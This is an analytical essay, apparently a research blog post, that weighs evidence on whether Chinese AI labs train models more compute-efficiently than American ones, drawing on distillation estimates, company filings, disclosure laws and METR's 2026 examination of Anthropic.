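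More recent examples support the same conclusion. DeepSeek began 2026 with a paper on a new way of connecting a model's layers. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek kicks off 2026 with paper signalling push to train bigger models* (2026) described the paper as part of DeepSeek's attempt to keep pace with better-funded American rivals. In July, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". About a week later Moonshot, which has roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reported that early assessments put K3 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, though behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argued that the Western consensus assumes that computing power determines capability.

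Hannah Petrovic tried to measure this advantage for the newsletter Exponential View, in an article listed in PulseAugur's *China's AI labs boost efficiency amid US chip export controls*. According to AgentWiki's account of the article, Chinese laboratories had about as much compute at the end of 2025 as American ones had in mid-2023. Scaling would predict a capability gap of two to three years, but the actual gap was six to eight months.

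But a laboratory that trains in 2025 with the compute of 2023 still has the methods of 2025. If compute and methods each account for half of progress, being two and a half years behind on compute alone would put a laboratory about 15 months behind in capability. The observed lag is seven to nine months shorter than that, which still needs explaining but is a much smaller difference than a comparison of compute alone suggests. Possible explanations include better Chinese methods and help from American models.

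The bigger problem with the examples is that people know about them because Chinese laboratories publish their designs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may use equivalent or better methods that nobody outside has seen. Mixture-of-experts designs also existed long before the export controls.

Epoch AI's Anson Ho expects laboratories with a lot of compute to innovate at least as fast as others. Researchers need compute to test ideas, especially to check whether a method still works in a large run. The richer laboratories can also hire the best people. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, while DeepSeek pays junior researchers the equivalent of $100,000 to $200,000. Ho adds that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed the modern Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models.

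This list is weaker evidence than it seems. The Transformer dates from 2017 and the best-known work on scaling laws from 2020, when DeepSeek didn't exist and American companies published more. Reasoning models are a better example because DeepSeek was already competing when OpenAI released o1 in 2024. Several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less compute, so the first laboratory to find a method isn't always the most efficient at using it. Ho's argument is a good reason not to assume that scarcity produces better methods, but it doesn't show how today's methods compare.

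Laboratories outside China can face scarcity too. ZDNet Korea's *AI 확장 시대 끝났다"…앤트로픽, 저비용·고효율 전략 승부수* reports that in January 2026 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said the company had repeatedly produced leading models with fewer resources than its competitors. She contrasted this with OpenAI's spending on chips and data centres. If having less compute than rivals encourages efficiency, it should have done so at Anthropic as well.

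Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. Sam McCandlish made the claim on 4 December 2026 and, IT之家 reports, acknowledged that the company has no access to other developers' training data. Anthropic knows exactly how much compute it uses but has to guess how much its rivals use. If it overestimates their compute, as outsiders overestimated Anthropic's, it will also overestimate its relative efficiency. If true, the claim would matter a great deal for a national comparison, because it would make an American laboratory the most efficient in the world.

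### Following the leader

Both countries' models could also end up close together if Chinese laboratories benefited from being second. A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind and needs much less effort to keep up. Distillation is one way to draft. A follower can also adopt methods that the leader has already shown to work, which saves the compute it would have spent on failed experiments. It can pick up ideas from blog posts and gossip, or steal them.

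A follower can also save money by buying data later. Leading laboratories pay high prices for new datasets and training environments, which sellers often offer more widely and cheaply some months later. A laboratory that waits could get the same training result while paying a tenth as much for the data. That makes its training more cost-efficient but doesn't reduce the FLOP of the final run.

ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. The estimate draws on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP calculates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates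 that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap, based partly on the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

If a 16-fold advantage in compute produces a 13-month lead, a seven-month lead corresponds to an advantage of only 16^(7/13), or about 4.5-fold. The Chinese laboratories then seem to be getting 16 ÷ 4.5, or about 3.6, times as much from their compute as the American ones. IFP and ChinaTalk attribute this difference to distillation and other forms of drafting, while proponents of the scarcity argument would attribute it to better methods.

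We can't tell from the 13-month lead which of them is right, because we would expect that lead if both sides were equally efficient. The case for drafting depends on the separate estimate of what distillation saves, and the savings in the experiments behind that estimate vary enormously between tests. The 16-fold figure also covers all the laboratories' compute, including what they use to serve customers, so 3.6 isn't a multiplier for training runs.

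ChinaTalk dismisses the efficiency explanation mainly because of Ho's argument, and adds that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones and that Chinese innovations spread to the United States. Ho similarly notes that big laboratories read the academic literature and can copy open models as easily as anyone. American laboratories therefore also benefit from others' work. V3's load balancing was available to all of them from December 2024, and any that adopted it would have removed part of DeepSeek's advantage without outsiders noticing.

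The cycling comparison leaves out the time a follower needs to use a rival's method. Ho points out that even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the rival kept improving. Following can therefore explain how Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier with less compute, but it could not explain one of them taking the lead.

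### Why a lag in months is not a measure of efficiency

Estimates of China's lag are much easier to find than estimates of its efficiency. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the lag at about six and a half months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Mozilla's September estimate for open-weight models, many of which are Chinese.

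| Source of the estimate | Date | Lag behind the American frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, for DeepSeek-V3 | January 2025 | 7 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek, for V4-Pro's reasoning | 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| Chan | April 2026 | several months or more |
| Mozilla, for open-weight models | September 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| 80,000 Hours | December 2026 | about 6.5 months |
| ChinaTalk | December 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

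The last two rows probably both rely on Epoch AI's index, so they don't confirm each other. DeepSeek's estimate is a little lower than most of the others. That is unsurprising for a company judging its own model, though DeepSeek was candid to publish a lag. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the lag because American laboratories often keep their best models internal for months before release, while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly.

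The lag may also be growing. Tom's Hardware reports that it could reach nine months. On Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, although a recent change to the tests put Chinese models somewhat further behind. The United States has tightened its rules on renting chips in Asia to Chinese companies, and Zhipu AI has reportedly postponed releases because it has fewer chips. A laboratory in that position falls further behind without becoming less efficient. American companies have also made their models harder to distil, so if the lag reaches nine months, it will be difficult to tell how much each change contributed.

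There can also be a large difference in efficiency when the lag is short. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 were practically level when measured in months, although their estimated compute differed about tenfold.

A lag can only be converted into efficiency with two more pieces of information, the compute of both models and the speed at which the frontier is moving. The model behind Epoch AI's estimate of sixfold yearly savings, in which capability rises by k for each unit of the logarithm of compute, gives the conversion:

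extra compute needed to catch up = e^(lag in years × yearly gain at the frontier ÷ k)

Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the frontier was gaining about 0.55 units a year on the study's scale, roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Its average for k was 0.168. At those values, a follower three months behind would need about 2.3 times as much compute to catch up by scale alone (e^(0.25 × 0.55 ÷ 0.168)).

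DeepSeek-V4-Pro can serve as a test because its pretraining took about 9.7×10^24 FLOP and DeepSeek published its own estimate of how far the model lags behind the frontier. The table shows how much compute DeepSeek's method would have needed to reach the frontier. The last column doubles the frontier's rate of progress, because METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

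| V4-Pro's lag | Frontier gains 0.55 a year | Frontier gains 1.1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.2×10^25 FLOP | 5.0×10^25 FLOP |
| 6 months | 5.0×10^25 FLOP | 2.6×10^26 FLOP |

Nesov's revised guess for Anthropic's Opus models from the first part of 2026 is 7.3×10^25 FLOP. If those models were at the frontier, DeepSeek's method would be 3.3 times as efficient as Anthropic's in the most favourable cell of the table and would need 3.6 times as much compute in the least favourable. Both results are consistent with what DeepSeek wrote about its own lag. Including the uncertainty in k and in Nesov's guess would widen the range. The calculation also leaves out V4-Pro's post-training and any help from other companies' models.

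## Getting evidence that the papers do not contain

The comparison of V4-Pro with Anthropic's models is inconclusive because it depends on a rough lag in months and a guess about Anthropic's compute. Outsiders can test the models and replace the lag with a measurement. The compute figure has to come from Anthropic, a regulator or someone to whom Anthropic gives access. The table starts with the evidence that outsiders can gather without a laboratory's help.

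| Source of evidence | Missing quantity it supplies | Laboratories it covers |
|---|---|---|
| New tests of downloadable models | capability under equal conditions | DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba and others that release weights |
| Repeated training | compute saved by a published technique | any laboratory that has described the technique |
| Company filings | total spending, most usefully on computing | MiniMax, Zhipu AI, Anthropic |
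| Legal documentation | compute of each model, for regulators only | companies that offer models in the European Union |
| Outside examiners | compute, efficiency and experiments | Anthropic |

### Testing the models again

Anyone with enough chips can run the same tests on every open-weight model, with the same prompts and the same limits on thinking. A simpler test for base models is to measure each model's loss on text published after the newest one came out, so that none of them has seen it. The loss should be measured in bits per byte so that differences between tokenizers don't affect the comparison.

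In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues measured the loss of about 30 public models on recent web pages, code and mathematics papers. They measured it in bits per character, which for plain English text equals bits per byte. The models' average scores on 12 benchmarks rose almost in a straight line as the loss fell, with a correlation of about −0.95. For base models, loss on fresh text therefore gives nearly the same ranking as a large set of benchmarks, and a developer can't train on that text in advance.

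The study is older than DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, but both have downloadable base versions, so someone could repeat it on them. DeepSeek's own comparison used the Pile, a collection that dates from 2020, and either company may have trained on parts of it. Llama was ahead there by only 0.006 bits per byte. A fresh test could detect a gap that small. Suppose the gap between the two models varies from document to document with a standard deviation of 0.05. The uncertainty in the average gap is then

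0.05 ÷ √(number of documents)

With 2,500 documents it is 0.001, a sixth of the gap. At 10,000 bytes per document, the sample would be about 6 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what a training run uses.

Converting the gap in loss into compute is harder, because the conversion depends on the lowest loss any model could reach, which nobody knows. The tester could avoid some of the guesswork by running the same text through all three sizes of Llama 3.1. Meta trained them on about the same amount of text, using roughly 7.5×10^23 FLOP for the smallest and 3.8×10^25 for the largest. The three losses would show how much Meta reduced loss by using 50 times more compute. But Meta only made the models larger, and a laboratory that also increased the amount of text would probably have reduced loss further.

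Testing on text from 2025 or later can also mislead, because language models wrote some of it. A model trained on ChatGPT's answers will predict ChatGPT's prose easily, so it will look better than it is. Transcripts of court hearings or parliamentary debates would be safer than web pages.

None of this works for closed models, because their developers don't usually let customers see the probability of every token in a text they submit. Outsiders can still run ordinary benchmarks on these models.

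### Repeating the training

A fully open model such as OLMo 3 comes with its data, code and settings, so outsiders can change only one design feature, train again and measure the effect. Marin, a project led from Stanford University, goes further by making its experiments public from the planning stage, including the ones that fail. Its account of the 32-billion-parameter model describes sudden jumps in the training loss that made the developers change the model's design partway through the run. Outsiders would need this kind of information, which laboratories rarely publish, to estimate how much compute goes into mistakes.

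At $2 a GPU-hour, repeating V3's pretraining would cost $5.3 million, and repeating Llama 3.1 405B's would cost about $62 million. Neither run could be repeated exactly, because neither company released its training data. A smaller experiment could still answer part of the question. A university group could train one model with V3's design and another with Llama's, both on OLMo's data. At the speed that both companies' chips reached, each run of 3×10^22 FLOP would take about 24,500 GPU-hours and cost $49,000. If V3's design saved a factor of five, it would explain most of DeepSeek's 11.6-fold advantage, and anyone can now copy that design. The remaining factor of 2.3 would come from data and from differences that appear only in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, which is a reason for caution about small experiments.

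The most useful test of a single published technique concerns Muon, an optimizer, which is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. For years most laboratories used AdamW. Moonshot reported in 2025 that Muon reached the same result with about half the compute, and it trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon. Wen, Hall and colleagues then compared Muon, AdamW and several other optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). They tuned each one separately, because a new method often looks good only when its inventors have tuned the old one less carefully. The best of the newer optimizers, including Muon, beat AdamW by a factor of 1.4 in models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 in models with 8 billion.

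The size of Muon's saving matters a lot when judging Moonshot's efficiency from K2. K2's pretraining took about 2.98×10^24 FLOP. A competitor using AdamW would have needed 6.0×10^24 to match it if Muon halves the compute, but only 3.3×10^24 if the factor is 1.1. Even the larger models in the experiment are small compared with K2, which uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so the saving in Moonshot's own run could differ. Still, a factor of two that a laboratory reports for its own technique is better treated as an upper estimate until someone else has tuned the alternative properly.

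Experiments like this can't measure unpublished techniques, and they are biased towards techniques that matter little for comparing laboratories. Once Moonshot had described Muon, every competitor could adopt it, and any advantage it gave Moonshot would shrink with the next round of models. A lasting difference in efficiency has to come from something competitors can't easily copy, such as secret methods, private data or experienced staff. An outsider who retested every published technique would still not know whether OpenAI trains more efficiently than DeepSeek.

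### Reading company filings

Publicly listed companies have to publish accounts, which can give some idea of the experiments behind a model. Zhipu AI and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Epoch AI used their filings to show that both use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese laboratories simply copy American methods, because copying would not require so many experiments. It also means that a final run's FLOP count covers less than half of the compute these two companies use to develop a model.

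You can't calculate a compute multiplier from the accounts alone. They record money, so converting the figures to compute requires assuming a price for chips, and they don't list individual training runs. The companies are also small. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined, and the gap with OpenAI is even wider. DeepSeek, which is privately owned and publishes no such accounts, could have quite different proportions.

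Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, before it sold shares on Nasdaq. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the main figures. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025, and a loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Adding the loss to the revenue gives operating costs of about $12.7 billion for 2025 and $17.0 billion for the half-year. Computing is the largest expense, and over the past three years it has far exceeded revenue.

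At the chip speed of V3 and Llama 3.1 and $2 a GPU-hour, a run at Kaplan's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would take 82 million GPU-hours and cost about $163 million, which is 1% of Anthropic's costs in the first half of 2026. Anthropic rents different chips on its own terms, but even at three times the price the run would be 3%. The other costs include experiments and the computing that serves Anthropic's customers, but the totals don't show how much goes to each. A separate figure for research and development would help, though it would still combine final runs with experiments.

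The prospectus also lists future commitments. CNA counts more than $500 billion promised to six partners over a decade, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Both totals are a good guide to what Anthropic expects to need, but they don't show what it used to train Claude.

One sentence in the filing is about training itself. According to the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the pretraining of a new frontier model "for more than a month" to better protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches complains that outsiders can't check the dates, but accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk is an advantage of filings over technical reports. Training dates also affect efficiency comparisons, as they did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a company has to disclose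 such details only when they matter to investors.

### Using disclosure laws

The European Union's AI Act comes closest of any law to requiring the number missing from the papers. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation that includes the compute used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The European Commission's guidelines let a company estimate compute either from its chips and their running time or from the model's design and number of tokens, the same two methods that outsiders use. The company's estimate should be accurate to within 30%. Outsiders misjudged Anthropic's Opus models by a factor of about four, if Nesov's revision is right.

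The Act also counts more compute than most outside estimates do. Its explanatory text includes pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. A company that used a stronger model to write its training text, as Microsoft did for phi-4, would have to include the compute used to generate that text.

But the public doesn't see the documentation. Companies give it to the Commission's AI Office or to national authorities on request, and officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Developers only have to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The Act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, requires its developer to notify the Commission, and provides for a public list of models that pose one. If a model were on that list, that would suggest it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but not how much more, and the Commission can also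 add models for other reasons.

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to keep the documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk, which is presumed above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP in total, well below that threshold. V4-Pro's pretraining alone took about 9.7×10^24, so post-training would push it over if it added just 3%, and V3.2's post-training added more than 10%. If DeepSeek offers V4-Pro in the EU, European officials may therefore be entitled to a figure that the technical report leaves out.

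California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and is weaker for this purpose. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses, and the largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but none of them has to publish the compute. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the threshold, so the reporting duties wouldn't cover them. A lower threshold, such as the 10^25 that McCandlish now favours, would cover them, but outsiders still wouldn't learn the compute unless legislators also required developers to publish it.

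The state rules may not last either. Tech Trenches reports that in October 2026 Anthropic was promoting a draft federal bill in Congress that would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation. Anthropic had supported SB 53 a year earlier, and after critics pointed out the conflict, one of its policy staff said the company would change the bill's wording.

### Sending in outside examiners

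METR has seen many of the quantities that outsiders lack, for one laboratory. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR access from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz quotes a list of the data, which includes training compute in many areas, utilisation, algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, data efficiency, and what Anthropic spends on running AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 staff. It didn't test the unreleased models itself, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

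METR set out to measure how fast Anthropic is improving, not to compare it with other companies. It estimated that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, based partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the pace rose by a factor of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, so the acceleration must have come from elsewhere.

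This has a consequence for efficiency. Suppose that before October 2025 half of Anthropic's yearly progress came from more compute and half from better methods and data. Call the old total 1. If the total is now 1.9 and compute still contributes 0.5, methods and data contribute 1.4, up from 0.5:

(1.9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 2.8

They would be improving 2.8 times as fast as before, or between 2 and 4.6 times as fast at the ends of METR's interval. A sixfold yearly saving is a reasonable allowance for models from 2024, but it could then be much too small for Anthropic's models from late 2026, and a competitor's model released a few months earlier would need a larger correction for its date.

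The calculation depends heavily on the 1.9 figure. Brinsa notes that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. At 1.1, methods and data would be improving only 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is.

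METR attributed most of the acceleration, about 80% by its own subjective estimate, to Anthropic's use of AI in research. The evidence for this is weaker. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very loose evidence, and staff did not agree on AI's share of the acceleration. One researcher explained that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. If METR is right, efficiency comparisons have a new gap, because counts of the final training run leave out the compute that runs Claude while it helps to develop the next Claude.

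### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published its general conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

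Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which McCandlish gave the same reason and added commercial sensitivity. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The reason is a good one for redacting methods, since a list of what worked would save a competitor many experiments. It is less convincing for totals and ratios, and Anthropic itself published the 10^26 ceiling a month later.

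The same investigation showed how much a public document can differ from a private one. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public wording was accurate if the central estimate was right, but it left readers with a lower impression of the speedup than the company's staff had.

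An examiner could settle the dispute over laboratories' efficiency by visiting two of them. It would need the compute used for each finished model, including post-training, and scores on tests that it had run itself. It could then publish only the multiplier, which would reveal neither company's methods. Both companies would have to agree, and the one found less efficient would have a reason to object. ETV Bharat reports that Amodei has proposed placing evaluators permanently inside the leading laboratories and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the idea. But examiners sent to monitor safety might not be authorized to publish such a number, and an arrangement between American companies would leave out DeepSeek and Moonshot.

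### The US government's testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models before their release and used to publish some of its results. In September 2025, for example, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Such tests measure the capabilities of open Chinese models and closed American ones, but not the compute used to train them. Having the same tester score both groups is valuable because laboratories choose which rivals to include in their own reports.

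In June 2026, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. People familiar with the matter said the halt would apply while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. OpenAI argued for preserving the centre's role.

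The halt lasted well beyond the summer. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The administration has also refused to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In September it had reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for the documents. Researchers who want scores from the same tester for both countries' models now have to rely on private organisations such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, which normally get access to a closed model only when its developer releases it.
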